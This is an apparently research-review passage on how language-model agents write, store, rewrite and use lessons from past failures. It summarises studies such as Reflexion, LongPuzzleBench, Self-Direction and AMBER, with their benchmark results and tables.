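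*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traced how Qwen-3 models save facts about a user and later answer questions from them. In models with 4 billion or more parameters, both tasks relied on the same small cluster of features in the late layers, which the underlying model already used to base its answers on any supplied text. So a model probably handles a remembered fact much as it handles other text in a prompt, which is a reason to expect the laboratory findings to apply to agent memory. However, the study covers only answers to questions, not lessons that should change an action.

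If anything, agents lean slightly towards their own writing, and none of this evidence suggests that they disregard their notes because they distrust it. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) gave models one passage they had written and one that a search had retrieved. On questions they always answered correctly with the retrieved passage alone, they got no more than about 22% right with both, because they favoured their own passage. They may have favoured it because a passage that a model writes from memory usually agrees with its training. A lesson written after a failure often has to contradict that training, so it may not have the same advantage.

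## Trials of agents that write themselves a lesson after failing

To test whether a lesson changes what an agent does next, researchers let the agent fail, have it write a lesson, and let it try again. The second attempt often goes better, but showing that the lesson was the reason is harder, because agents sometimes succeed on a retry without a lesson. When retries keep failing, the agent has often misunderstood why it first failed.

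### How Reflexion works

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, introduced the method that many later trials build on. Each attempt goes through four steps:

1. The agent attempts the task, and the harness records its actions and what it observed.
2. An evaluator judges the attempt. Depending on the task, this is a comparison with the right answer, a set of tests, another model or a simple rule.
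3. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the record, the verdict and any earlier lessons, then writes a short text about what went wrong and what to do instead.
4. The harness resets the task and puts the latest lessons, usually one to three, into the agent's context window for the next attempt.

In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then walked to desk 2 and tried to use the lamp, but nothing happened. In its lesson, it wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next attempt it went to desk 1, took the mug and turned on the lamp. The useful part of the lesson was the lamp's location, since the agent didn't follow its own advice about the order, which had not been the problem.

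With lessons, the agent completed 130 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 rounds of retries, 22 percentage points more than with retries alone. The evaluator there was a simple rule that counted an attempt as failed if the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same result, or took more than 30 actions. The table shows results for GPT-4 on other tasks.

| Task | GPT-4 alone | With Reflexion |
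|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, with Wikipedia search | 39% | 51% |
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| HumanEval, 50 hard problems in Rust | 60.0% | 68.0% |
| LeetCode, 40 hard problems | 7.5% | 15.0% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% |

On HotPotQA, Shinn and colleagues also tested whether a lesson helps agents that already have the record of their last attempt. Agents given both scored 8 points higher than agents given only the record.

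The method didn't help on WebShop, where an agent must find and buy a product that fits a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds on 100 tasks because the agent wasn't improving and its lessons weren't useful. They attribute this to the task, which requires an agent to try very different search terms. The method also didn't help StarChat-beta, a weak model that solved 26% of the HumanEval problems with or without it.

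### Knowing whether the attempt failed

The drop on MBPP came from the evaluator. For programming tasks, the agent writes its own tests and stops when its program passes them. Only 1.4% of the programs that passed on HumanEval were wrong, compared with 16.3% on MBPP. The agent submitted the wrong programs without writing a lesson.

Shinn and colleagues tested the method on the 50 Rust problems with parts of it removed. With lessons but no tests, the agent solved 52%, worse than the 60% it solved in a single attempt. Without tests it couldn't tell when to stop, so it kept editing programs that already worked. With tests but no written lessons it solved 60%, and with both it solved 68%. Each gap of 8 points is only four problems, but the pattern suggests that written lessons help only when the agent can reliably tell whether its program works.

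*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) generalized this objection. In Reflexion's HotPotQA test, the harness compared every answer with the correct one and let the agent retry only the questions it had got wrong, so a right answer could never become a wrong one. Huang and colleagues repeated such tests with and without using the correct answers to decide which questions to retry, asking models to answer, review their answer, and answer again.

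| Model and test | First answer | Retries only wrong answers | One review, no help | Two reviews, no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school maths (GSM8K) | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-3.5, school maths (GSM8K) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |

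Huang and colleagues found that models never became more accurate by reviewing their answers without outside help. In school maths, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. The researchers concluded that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, may have changed this. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in partly finished reasoning and had models continue it. DeepSeek-R1 was the only model tested that recovered without a meaningful loss of accuracy. So at least one reasoning model could find an error without anyone pointing it out.

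*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that adding self-correction steps after the answer helped reasoning models only marginally, and suggests that these models already do most of this checking while producing their first answer. The effect seems to depend on the task in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026). Revising appears to have raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 from 66.6% to 77.8% on questions about cause and effect, but lowered that of an 8-billion-parameter version from 85.4% to 83.6% on yes-or-no questions.

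These experiments test single answers. A working agent usually gets some outside feedback, such as an error message or a failed build, so it depends less on its own judgment. It still depends on that judgment when a command succeeds but does the wrong thing.

### What plain retries achieve

A reliable verdict creates a different problem for the researcher. Suppose an agent has a 15% chance of completing a task on any attempt, learns nothing between attempts, and stops when it succeeds. Its chance of success within k attempts is

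1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent has a 15% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt and learns nothing from its lessons, it still has about a 56% chance of solving the task within five attempts. A chart of the share of tasks solved so far would rise steadily, as though the agent were learning. To show that the lessons helped, a researcher has to compare retries with lessons to the same number of retries without them.

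Shinn and colleagues compared plain retries with retries that used lessons on HotPotQA, and reported that plain retries never solved a question the agent had failed at first. In *VRL-Bench* (2026), however, plain retries raised the share of solved questions from 36% to 50% over five attempts on 100 HotPotQA questions. Retries with lessons were one or two percentage points ahead on the second to fourth attempts but ended at 49%.

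Lessons helped much more in *DecompGym* (2026), where agents design algorithms that split a large problem into smaller ones. After 119 failed first attempts, one retry succeeded 94 times with a lesson and 67 times without one. After ten attempts, agents had solved 970 of 972 cases with lessons and 963 without them, so the lessons mostly saved time.

The feedback in *DecompGym* was unusually informative because a judge explained in writing why it rejected an agent's method, for example because the agent claimed without proof that its solution was the best possible. The agent used these reasons to write its lesson. After such a rejection, the judge accepted the method on the next attempt in 42 of 44 cases with a lesson and 40 of 101 without. But retries without a lesson started again from only the original task, so much of the gain may have come from the judge's explanation rather than the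 agent's diagnosis. Lessons did not help GPT-6 Luna, whose solutions mostly fell short on quality. Within three attempts, it solved 75 of 81 problems with lessons and 76 without.

### LongPuzzleBench and the unannounced dead end

*LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on failures that come with no explanation. It has 114 levels in six puzzle games, which agents play from screenshots by clicking or dragging. In one game, Bolt Unscrew, the player moves screws into free holes to release boards. A screw that moves without releasing a board uses up a hole, and once all the holes are full, the player can't finish the level. The game then rejects every further move without announcing the failure, and a rejected move looks the same as a missed click.

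For the main memory test, Zhang and colleagues took 24 failures from the hard levels of this game. They restarted each level from the beginning under three conditions:

- the harness erased the agent's history of the failed attempt;
- the agent kept that history;
- the agent got a summary it had written itself, with what it had tried, the suspected causes and a strategy for the next attempt.

GPT-5.6 Sol made these 72 retries. In a follow-up, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna made 54 more from six other starting failures. Each retry could last up to five minutes.

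None of the 126 retries completed the level, and in 79% of them the agent ended in the same dead end as before. Memory had some effect on its behavior, because the first move differed between conditions in 20 of the 24 cases. In the follow-up, the agent returned to the old dead end in 12 of 18 retries with the history erased, 16 of 18 with the history, and 15 of 18 with the summary. These differences are too small to show that memory made things worse.

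The summaries help explain why memory didn't improve the results. In all 24, the agent blamed execution or missing observations, saying, for example, that a click had not registered. It never mentioned that the holes had run out or proposed a different plan, and in 15 summaries it told itself to carry on with the plan that had just failed.

An agent that followed such a summary would fill the holes again. Its ignore rate would be zero, and its behavior would change whenever someone changed the summary, but it would still lose. Following its own note also wouldn't help an agent that breaks the build with `make clean-all` and notes only that the build needs a second try. Better search or a more prominent place in the context window would only make an agent more likely to follow the false lesson.

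The agents sometimes lacked the evidence they needed because their histories often ended before the final screen. Several of these histories, however, already showed the holes filling up.

Another experiment suggests that the agents could use a correct diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues put GPT-5.6 Sol into 24 lost positions. Without a hint, it got back to a playable board in 8 cases, and in 16 it treated the rejected moves as execution errors. When the instructions correctly stated that the position was lost and required recovery, it got back to a playable board in 23 cases.

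Of the 45 runs that recovered after the agent was told that the board was lost, with or without the name of the restart button, 34 ended in a new dead end. The agents didn't know which of their moves had lost the board. Knowing the rules wasn't enough either, since a card explaining each game's rules raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average level completion across all the games from 50% to only 60%.

The retries are also weak evidence about lessons because the task may have been too hard for any lesson to help. Agents with no memory completed no levels either. Even GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested, finished only three of the eight hard Bolt Unscrew levels when it couldn't write code, while a human finished all eight. The missing test is a retry with a correct lesson written by someone who knows why the attempt failed.

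### Repairs that last

An agent that succeeds on a retry may fail the same task again later. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) measured how long repairs last. Their method, Self-Direction, stores lessons in weights instead of notes. After a failure, the agent reviews its record and writes up to 24 short examples of what it should have done. The system trains an adapter on these examples, which is a small set of extra weights attached to the otherwise unchanged model. For Qwen3.6-27B, training takes about a minute and a half on one high-end processor. When the agent later fails a similar task, the system finds the adapter by comparing task descriptions and attaches it for the retry.

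Kansal and colleagues tested the method on 185 tasks the agent had failed: 101 research questions from GAIA, 44 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 40 office tasks from Claw-Eval. They gave the agent each task three more times, with or without Self-Direction, and allowed up to two attempts each time. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Outcome | Plain retries | Self-Direction |
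|---|---|---|
| Solved at the first encounter | 42 (22.7%) | 52 (28.1%) |
| Solved at the first two | 22 (11.9%) | 40 (21.6%) |
| Solved at all three | 18 (9.7%) | 35 (18.9%) |
| Share of first-encounter repairs that lasted through the third | 42.9% | 67.3% |

Self-Direction was only ten tasks ahead on the first retry. Its larger advantage was that its repairs lasted more often, so a test that stopped after one retry would have missed most of the benefit. But 43% of repairs lasted when the agent had learned nothing, presumably because it had originally failed those tasks by bad luck. Even with Self-Direction, the agent failed 150 of the 185 tasks at least once more.

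Most of the gain also came from GAIA, which accounted for 13 of the 17 extra tasks solved at all three encounters. Three were from Claw-Eval and one from Terminal-Bench.

Self-Direction's results are good evidence that an agent can learn from its own failures, but weak evidence that agents follow written notes. An adapter changes the model itself, so the agent doesn't have to follow a note in its context. On all 165 GAIA tasks, Self-Direction reached 55.8%, compared with 45.5% when the agent had its reflections in the context window. Three plain attempts reached 49.7%, so written reflections apparently did worse than trying again, although the number of attempts may have differed. Luck also contributed to Self-Direction's score, since seven of the 28 tasks it rescued were solved on a last attempt without an adapter.

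### Wrong, vague or unused

When a lesson doesn't help, it may be wrong or too vague to apply, or the agent may have failed to use a good one. Researchers have to read the lessons to tell these cases apart.

Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, examined old Reflexion runs with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They counted an agent as stuck on a task if at least half of its later lessons were near copies of earlier ones. In ALFWorld, this was true of 16 of the 50 tasks that produced lessons. None of the 121 lessons from those 16 tasks mentioned the right object. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its lessons were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the correct task description was in its context window every time.

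A fault in the logs, such as lessons filed under the wrong task, could also explain a result as extreme as zero out of 121. Dixit and colleagues then ran the 16 tasks again with an empty memory. The agent solved two on the first attempt. Those two had taken seven and eight trials in the original runs, so the lessons had probably held the agent back there. It failed the other 14 in all ten attempts. GPT-4o mini named the right object in every lesson but still solved only two of the tasks, so the false lessons were not the only obstacle in most of them.

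Lessons from WebShop were more often vague. In 121 of 218 lessons from stuck tasks, the agent noted a symptom, such as having clicked the wrong item, without working out whether the size, the color or the price was wrong. Such a lesson is true but gives the agent little to act on. Dixit and colleagues blame feedback that reports only success or failure. In HumanEval, where a failed test shows which case went wrong, the agent got stuck on 4 of 23 problems, compared with 55 of 67 tasks in WebShop, though the tasks also differ in many other ways. Even with tests, the agent wrote nearly the same diagnosis nine times for one program that never finished running, without identifying the input that caused the problem.

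*BenchTrace* (2026) tests whether an agent noticed that it had failed, found the step where things went wrong, and identified the cause. Agents that did all three were significantly more likely to avoid the failure later. Nearly all agents noticed the failure, so noticing it did not predict whether they would avoid it. Finding the right step but not the right cause was associated with a lower chance of avoiding it. These findings fit the WebShop results, but they are correlations, and agents that can diagnose a failure may simply be better at the task.

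To show that an agent did not use a sound lesson, researchers need a lesson they know is correct, a task where it applies, and an agent that could act on it. None of the trials so far meets all three conditions, so failed retries are poor evidence that agents disregard their lessons. The experiments with scrambled lessons test use more directly, and in *LongPuzzleBench* the agent used the one true statement it received.

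### The same task and a new one

Retrying the same task is an easy test of a lesson. In Reflexion, the agent doesn't need to search for the lesson or recognise that it applies. The lesson can also be mostly a piece of the answer. "The lamp is on desk 1" helps when the agent retries the task but is useless in another room. On a new task, the agent has to work out which part of its experience still applies. The lesson about `make clean-all` falls between these two cases because the command stays the same but the request that leads the agent to run it changes.

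Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, measured whether learning from failure helps an agent on the task it failed and on unseen tasks. They gave agents tasks that the same model had already failed three times and let them learn only from further failures, without telling them which attempts had failed. The agent retried the task after each update to its stored experience, and at intervals it also attempted a fixed set of unseen tasks. The study covers ten models, three learning systems and four environments. The lessons helped agents solve some of the tasks they had failed, but rarely produced lasting gains on unseen tasks and sometimes made the agents worse at them.

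Many of the lessons were wrong. The researchers checked them by hand and found that GPT-5.6 Sol had misidentified the cause of failure in 25% to 39% of them, and Qwen3.5-27B in 31% to 53%, depending on the environment. Other lessons began with a correct observation but left out the conditions under which it applied. In one case, "go back before a new search" became a rule to always go back from a results page.

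Zhao and colleagues then kept only the lessons that a person had verified as correct, in five combinations of model, learning system and environment. Success on retries rose modestly in all five. In four of them, the final score on unseen tasks was no better than with no lessons. The researchers found that the lessons were tied to particular steps and conditions of the original task, so an agent may have been right not to use them on a different task, even though they were correct.

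Learning from successful attempts helped agents more on unseen tasks than learning from failures. Telling the agents their scores or letting them investigate a failure further gave only limited gains. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents can see a whole working procedure in a success, but only what went wrong in a failure.

Kansal and colleagues did find that lessons transferred. They trained 28 adapters on failed easy tasks from GAIA and applied them to 86 harder ones. Success rose from 40.7% to 51.2%, compared with 43% from a second attempt alone. The two studies differ in when the agent uses its lessons. Self-Direction first attempts every task without a lesson and attaches an adapter only after learning that the attempt failed, so a bad lesson can't spoil a task the agent would have solved without it. The agents in the other study carried their lessons into every new task. That is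 closer to how agents with an always-loaded file work, and outside a benchmark, often nobody tells an agent that its first attempt failed.

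## Trials in which lessons are rewritten over many tasks

An agent that carries its lessons into every new task soon has more than it can use. Many systems therefore rewrite them as fewer, more general notes. In trials that run for hundreds of tasks, the notes often help at first and then get worse, because rewriting removes the details that made them usable.

### Why systems rewrite their notes

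Lessons are rewritten partly to save space. Reflexion keeps only the latest few lessons about a single task, but an agent that works on a project for a year can't do that. Rewriting is also meant to reduce repetition, a problem that *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes from work on IBM's agents. If five tasks each teach an agent that a service returns its results in pages, the agent writes the lesson down five times. A search for relevant notes then returns several copies, which crowd out everything else. Designers also hope that a rule drawn from many cases will apply to new ones better than a record of any single case.

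Usually, after the agent finishes a task or a batch of tasks, a model reads the new records alongside the current notes, then adds, merges, rewrites or deletes notes. The result replaces the old version and becomes the starting point for the next update, so a detail has to survive every rewrite to stay in the notes. As a hypothetical example, a detail with a 98% chance of surviving each rewrite would have a 36% chance of surviving 50 rewrites and a 2% chance of surviving 200.

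### Notes that help, then stop helping

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this loop with experience they knew to be good. Their main test, ARC-AGI Stream, uses puzzles made of colored grids. The model sees pairs of grids, before and after a change, and writes a Python program that makes the same change. Each puzzle combines one of six ways of choosing objects, such as taking the largest or those inside a frame, with one of seven operations, such as recoloring or shifting them. The researchers therefore know which puzzles belong together.

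Researchers gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 puzzles it had solved without notes, and had it write lessons from them. It then tried the same puzzles again with the lessons in its context window. It solved 18 when it had written the lessons from all 19 solutions at once, but 10 when it had updated them after each puzzle, for ten rounds.

Luck accounts for part of that fall, since the researchers had picked puzzles the model had just solved, and a perfect score is hard to repeat. Over ten repeats of the experiment, the model solved 70.0% of the puzzles with lessons written in one go and 55.8% with lessons updated puzzle by puzzle. On a larger set of 33 puzzles, it solved 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. The selection of puzzles may have inflated the score without notes, but it can't explain the drop between the first round and the tenth.

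Results in other environments followed a similar pattern. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, notes were most useful after about 20 updates and then became less useful through the hundredth. In WebShop, agents scored 0.64 with notes drawn from 8 examples and 0.20 with notes drawn from 128, the same as with no notes.

Zhang and colleagues also let recent models manage their own notes in a coding agent, where the models could inspect, revise or delete anything. The table shows the share of 50 puzzles each model solved.

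| Model | No notes | Best point | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The best of several scores partly reflects luck, so some decline from it is expected. GPT-5.5's best score was only one puzzle above its score without notes, and Claude Sonnet 5 still gained from its notes at the end. The other two models each lost 11 puzzles, which is harder to attribute to chance.

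Longer prompts don't explain the decline. When the researchers padded the prompt with other puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, accuracy fell by less than four points.

### What gets lost

The researchers kept successive versions of the notes, which show how a lesson became less specific as it was rewritten. In one run on ALFWorld, GPT-5-nano maintained an ExpeL list, in which lessons gain votes as the model confirms or edits them. At first, the top lesson had 28 votes and gave a concrete tip for tasks that involve examining one object with another: find both objects, then use the direct command before moving anything. After 80 updates it had become general advice to prefer the simplest action that makes progress. After 200 it had 99 votes and began "Prioritize actions that directly advance the current subgoal". The lesson kept its votes each time it was rewritten, so the most trusted lesson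 on the list was too general to have much effect on what any agent did.

Another ALFWorld run started with ten good lessons written by GPT-5.4, which GPT-5-nano then rewrote 200 times. After 20 rewrites, the notes still included a useful shortcut (an agent can cool an object with the fridge without putting it inside), but after 200 it was gone. Of the 38 notes at the end, 21 opened with advice to light everything with the desk lamp, which matters in only 8 of the 48 test tasks. Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of the 48 tasks with the original lessons, 22 with the final ones, and 19 with none. A larger, stronger model than GPT-5-nano might have done better, although GPT-5.4's results also got worse when it rewrote its own notes in the puzzle experiment.

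Sometimes the loss is sudden. In a similar run, one update merged 50 notes into a single ten-step procedure, cutting the text from 48,506 characters to 1,960. The number of tasks Qwen3.5-27B completed fell from 37 to 24.

Agents often followed the damaged notes as written. After ten passes over the 19 puzzles, one set of notes had shrunk to a single entry, a procedure for treating the largest object as a frame, deleting it and everything outside it, and hollowing out what was inside. GPT-5.4 then got a new puzzle that required erasing every object of one color. Its program was right on all ten test grids when it had no notes, but when it had the entry, it treated the color as the frame's color, applied the procedure, and got none right.

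In a WebShop experiment, one of eight notes told the agent to keep turning pages until a suitable product appeared, without defining "suitable". When the researchers deleted this note, GPT-5.4-mini went to another page of results 181 times instead of 421, and bought exactly the right product in 14 of 50 tasks instead of 7.

An agent can do better by ignoring such notes. Zhang and colleagues searched automatically for a better prompt to accompany the degraded puzzle notes, and the prompt they found raised accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3%. It told the model to work out the answer from the examples first and to treat any note as a tentative hint.

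### Which part of the update does the damage

An update can lose information when it first turns a solution into a lesson, when old lessons bias the new ones, or when it edits a lesson that was fine. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these causes by giving GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order and restricting what it could do at each update.

| What the model may do at each update | Accuracy after 400 puzzles |
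|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

The model scored 38.6% without any notes, so after rewriting, the notes were only slightly better than nothing, while deleting whole lessons seemed to help. Even the best set of lessons was less useful than the raw solutions, presumably because the model lost some information when it first summarised them.

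The order of the middle rows is less certain than the gap between the first and the last. Similar setups varied by several points from run to run, and hiding the old lessons didn't help consistently when the model updated its notes after every eight puzzles. Hiding them also kept the model from spotting duplicates, so the notes eventually outgrew the context window.

### What agents keep when they can choose

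In another version of the puzzle test, the model had separate stores for raw solutions and lessons. At each step it could keep a solution, delete an entry, or combine several solutions into a lesson. Agents with this choice quickly filled the solution store, whether it held 50 or 100, and wrote few lessons.

Most of the benefit also came from the raw solutions. An agent that could read only its raw solutions did nearly as well as one that could also read its lessons, and an agent that could read only its lessons never did better than one with no notes. Preventing the agent from writing lessons did not hurt its performance. When the researchers forced it to consolidate at every step, it often merged puzzles of different kinds, although it could keep them apart when it had time to collect examples.

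Letting agents choose whether to consolidate didn't always raise their scores. In one set of ten-run averages, agents with the choice scored 49.0% with one puzzle per update, against 43.2% for those forced to consolidate. With eight puzzles per update, agents with the choice scored 39.8%, against 47.8% for the others.

Keeping records worked well on ALFWorld too. GPT-5.4-mini completed 51.6% of tasks without notes, 91.1% with a record of every past attempt, and between 57.1% and 75.3% with three systems that distil lessons. This fits the finding from the scrambled notes that agents depend more on records than on lessons. But a model had already summarised each record and added some advice, so the comparison is mainly evidence against merging lessons across attempts, and weaker evidence against summarising a single attempt. On AppWorld, however, where agents write code to operate simulated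 apps for email, payments and shopping, Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with one of the lesson systems (74%) than with all the records (66%).

### Errors that come back after deletion

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) argue in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that deleting a harmful rule may not be enough, because the rule has already affected what the agent did. A faulty rule leads to an action, the action goes into the agent's records, and a model that later reads those records writes a new rule with the same fault. They call this process error reproduction.

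In the invented example of the broken build, suppose an agent wrongly notes that the build is unreliable and needs a second try. Agents then routinely run the build twice. A developer deletes the note, but the logs still contain many sessions in which an agent built the project twice and succeeded. A model asked to find good habits in those logs could easily recommend building twice.

The chance of this happening in a single update is a product:

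P = q × α × η

Here q is the chance that the records the model reads come from a session with a faulty rule in its context window, α is the chance that the model then writes a faulty rule, and η is the chance that the system stores it. With made-up values of q = 0.5, α = 0.4 and η = 0.9, the result is 18%. Deleting the original rule doesn't change the old records, so q can stay high. A system can lower q by not showing the model those records, or lower η by checking new rules before storing them.

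Wang and colleagues compared four designs:

- trajectory memory stores raw records of past attempts;
- abstraction memory stores rules and summaries drawn from them;
- joint memory stores both;
- Anti-Persistence, their own design, stores only the records and their outcomes, and writes any guidance afresh for each task.

With Anti-Persistence, the agent fetches up to five records of similar tasks. It may use them as they are, or have a model turn them into patterns to imitate, a plan, or a list of mistakes to avoid. It chooses by how well each option has worked on similar tasks, with a small penalty for the extra model call. The agent discards any guidance the model wrote when the task ends, but it keeps the records, so an error in them can still affect later tasks.

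The agents learned from 500 practice attempts in each environment and then tried tasks they had not seen. The table shows the share of ALFWorld tasks they completed.

| Memory | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 70.4% | 72.7% |
| ExpeL | 7.2% | 88.0% | 96.7% |
| Trajectory | 41.6% | 84.4% | 96.0% |
| Abstraction | 42.7% | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Joint | 33.3% | 81.9% | 95.3% |
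| Anti-Persistence | 54.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% |

ExpeL, which stores lessons, did far worse than an agent with no memory when run with Llama-4-Scout, but much better with the other two models. Stored lessons are therefore not harmful in themselves, and a result from one model is weak evidence about another. Across three environments and three models, Anti-Persistence completed an average of 59.9% of tasks, compared with 53.5% for trajectory memory, 49.3% for joint memory and 49.0% for abstraction memory.

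In a more controlled comparison, the researchers changed only whether Anti-Persistence kept its guidance for later tasks. Keeping it lowered Llama-4-Scout's success on ALFWorld from 54.7% to 26.7% and Qwen3-Coder-Next's from 96.0% to 92.7%. This is good evidence against storing that guidance, at least for the weaker model. It doesn't show that the agent copied errors from old rules into new ones, since a single bad rule can do harm every time the agent retrieves it.

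The evidence for the full loop is only an association. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule if agents did at least five points worse on tasks where they had retrieved it than on tasks where they hadn't. In most of the six settings, rules written from records made under a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged, by up to 55 percentage points. But a sound rule for difficult tasks would also be flagged, and so would later rules for the same tasks. The researchers don't claim to have shown cause and effect or report how many rules were in each group.

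The evidence is better for the last step, turning a record into a new rule. In one of the puzzle runs, Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 its failed programs, expecting it to remove bad lessons, but it wrote a new lesson about shifting the strokes of letter-like shapes. No puzzle required such a shift. They traced the lesson to a line of code that recurred in the failed programs and erased the leftmost cell of a row. GPT-5.4 had apparently mistaken its own error for a rule of the puzzles.

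Another test, on 30 AppWorld tasks, suggests that a single wrong rule often does little damage. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 23% of the tasks without rules. It completed 40% with correct rules, or about five more tasks, and 20% with deliberately wrong ones, or about one fewer.

### Merging lessons at IBM

The IBM study shows that merging lessons can work when done carefully. Jayaram and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 write one to three lessons after each of 147 AppWorld attempts, for a total of 290. The model then merged lessons only if following one amounted to following the other, and the software carried over any lesson the model left out. This produced 191 guidelines, 144 of which came from a single lesson. Each guideline included a count of how many lessons it came from.

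An earlier prompt asked for a small set of highly relevant rules, and the model returned 12 that read well. The table shows how many of the 168 test tasks each of two models completed with different numbers of guidelines it had written itself.

| Model | Guidelines supplied | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | None | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12, the compressed set | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47, each from two or more lessons | 85.7% |
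| DeepSeek-V3.2 | All 191 | 89.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 39.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 29, selected for each task | 55.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | All 199 | 51.2% |

The compressed set gave DeepSeek less than a third of the benefit of the full set. Jayaram and colleagues attribute the difference to the lessons that had come up only once, which a summariser tends to drop as unimportant. In the table, those lessons account for only about half of the difference, since going from 12 guidelines to 47 helped almost as much as adding the 144 one-off lessons. A warning about `make clean-all` would probably be a one-off lesson too, because an agent that has learned it should have no reason to write it again.

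The best amount of memory seems to depend on the model. DeepSeek did best with all its guidelines, while gpt-oss-120b, a weaker model, did best with a selection. GLM-5 scored 87.5% with or without guidelines. The researchers suggest that a weak model is overwhelmed by a long list, but the evidence for this is limited. gpt-oss-120b's two results differ by seven tasks, the researchers treat differences under about five as noise, and they compared the options on the test tasks. The result for strong models is firmer because it held in a second agent, IBM's CUGA. There, GLM-5.3-Flash completed 87.8% of tasks without guidelines, 88.4% with 29 and 93.2% with all 164.

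These gains are consistent with the decline in the puzzle experiments, because IBM's pipeline merged its lessons in a single pass and kept the unusual ones, while the puzzle notes went through hundreds of rewrites.

Like the 99 votes in ExpeL, a count of how often a lesson recurs doesn't show whether the lesson is right. One well-supported guideline told DeepSeek to keep requesting pages until a page came back with fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the service returned 5 items per page by default, so the agent stopped after the first page and failed a task it had completed without guidelines. The researchers fixed the guideline by hand, telling the agent to set the limit itself and continue until a page was empty.

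### An error message overwritten

Rewriting can also erase a correction within a single task. In *AMBER*, Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of agent to use websites. At each step, both see the current page and their notes, but not the earlier pages. One kind replaces its notes at every step, while the other, AMBER, can only add to them, so its notes stay in its context window until the task ends.

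In one task on a map website, both agents tried at step 4 to empty a text box with `clear()`, a command their software doesn't support. Both got an error message and recorded it at step 5. AMBER kept its record, never used the command again, and answered at step 13. The other agent rewrote its notes at step 6 and left out the error. At step 12 it called `clear()` again and got another error. In its reasoning at step 13 it noted that the command wasn't allowed, but it didn't write this down, and at step 15 it tried `clear()` on a different box.

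Two steps after an error, only 25.6% of the overwriting agent's runs still had the error message in their notes, and after five steps, 0.8% did. On average, the overwriting agent repeated a rejected command 1.95 times, compared with 1.29 for AMBER. It repeated the command six or more times after 15.4% of errors, compared with 3.3% for AMBER.

AMBER completed 36.9% of tasks and the overwriting agent 32.8%. When the researchers trained the overwriting agent on better examples of what to keep, it reached 35.6%, so a model can learn to preserve more of what matters. AMBER's notes grow with every step, and by step 30 its prompt is about 7,400 tokens long, compared with 4,000 for the overwriting agent. That growth is manageable within one task but wouldn't be over months of work.

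AMBER still had 1.29 repeats, even though nothing had erased its notes. It may have failed to record some of the errors and disregarded its notes on others. In another task, the overwriting agent disregarded a record that was still in view. It recorded that `clear()` was invalid, then called it again at the next step. It then replaced the record with a note that the field had been cleared, and used the command eight times in all.

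If the two agents are otherwise comparable, about a third of the overwriting agent's repeats happened because it had erased its notes. Someone who saw only its commands would have thought it was ignoring its notes every time. The same mistake is easy to make with lessons kept over many tasks, because a note may still exist after rewriting has removed the useful part. To tell whether an agent ignored a lesson or rewriting removed it, an observer needs earlier versions of the note, which a system that overwrites its notes doesn't keep.

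## Experiments with outdated or wrong notes

Most of the evidence so far suggests that agents underuse their notes, but in other experiments they followed notes they had good reason to doubt. In an example from *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026), an agent asked to pay a friend looks up the friend's number in the contacts app, finds the matching account on the payment service Venmo, sends the money and saves the account in its notes. Later the details change and the agent gets the same request. It uses the saved account without checking the contacts, and the money goes to a stranger.

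### Instruction files that no longer match the code

A line such as "Use print() for progress messages" in a CLAUDE.md file looks like a command, but it also records what the code did when someone wrote the line. If the team later switches to Python's logging module, the line may stay in the file. After the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, a file for agents still described it as a React 18 project for 13 days.

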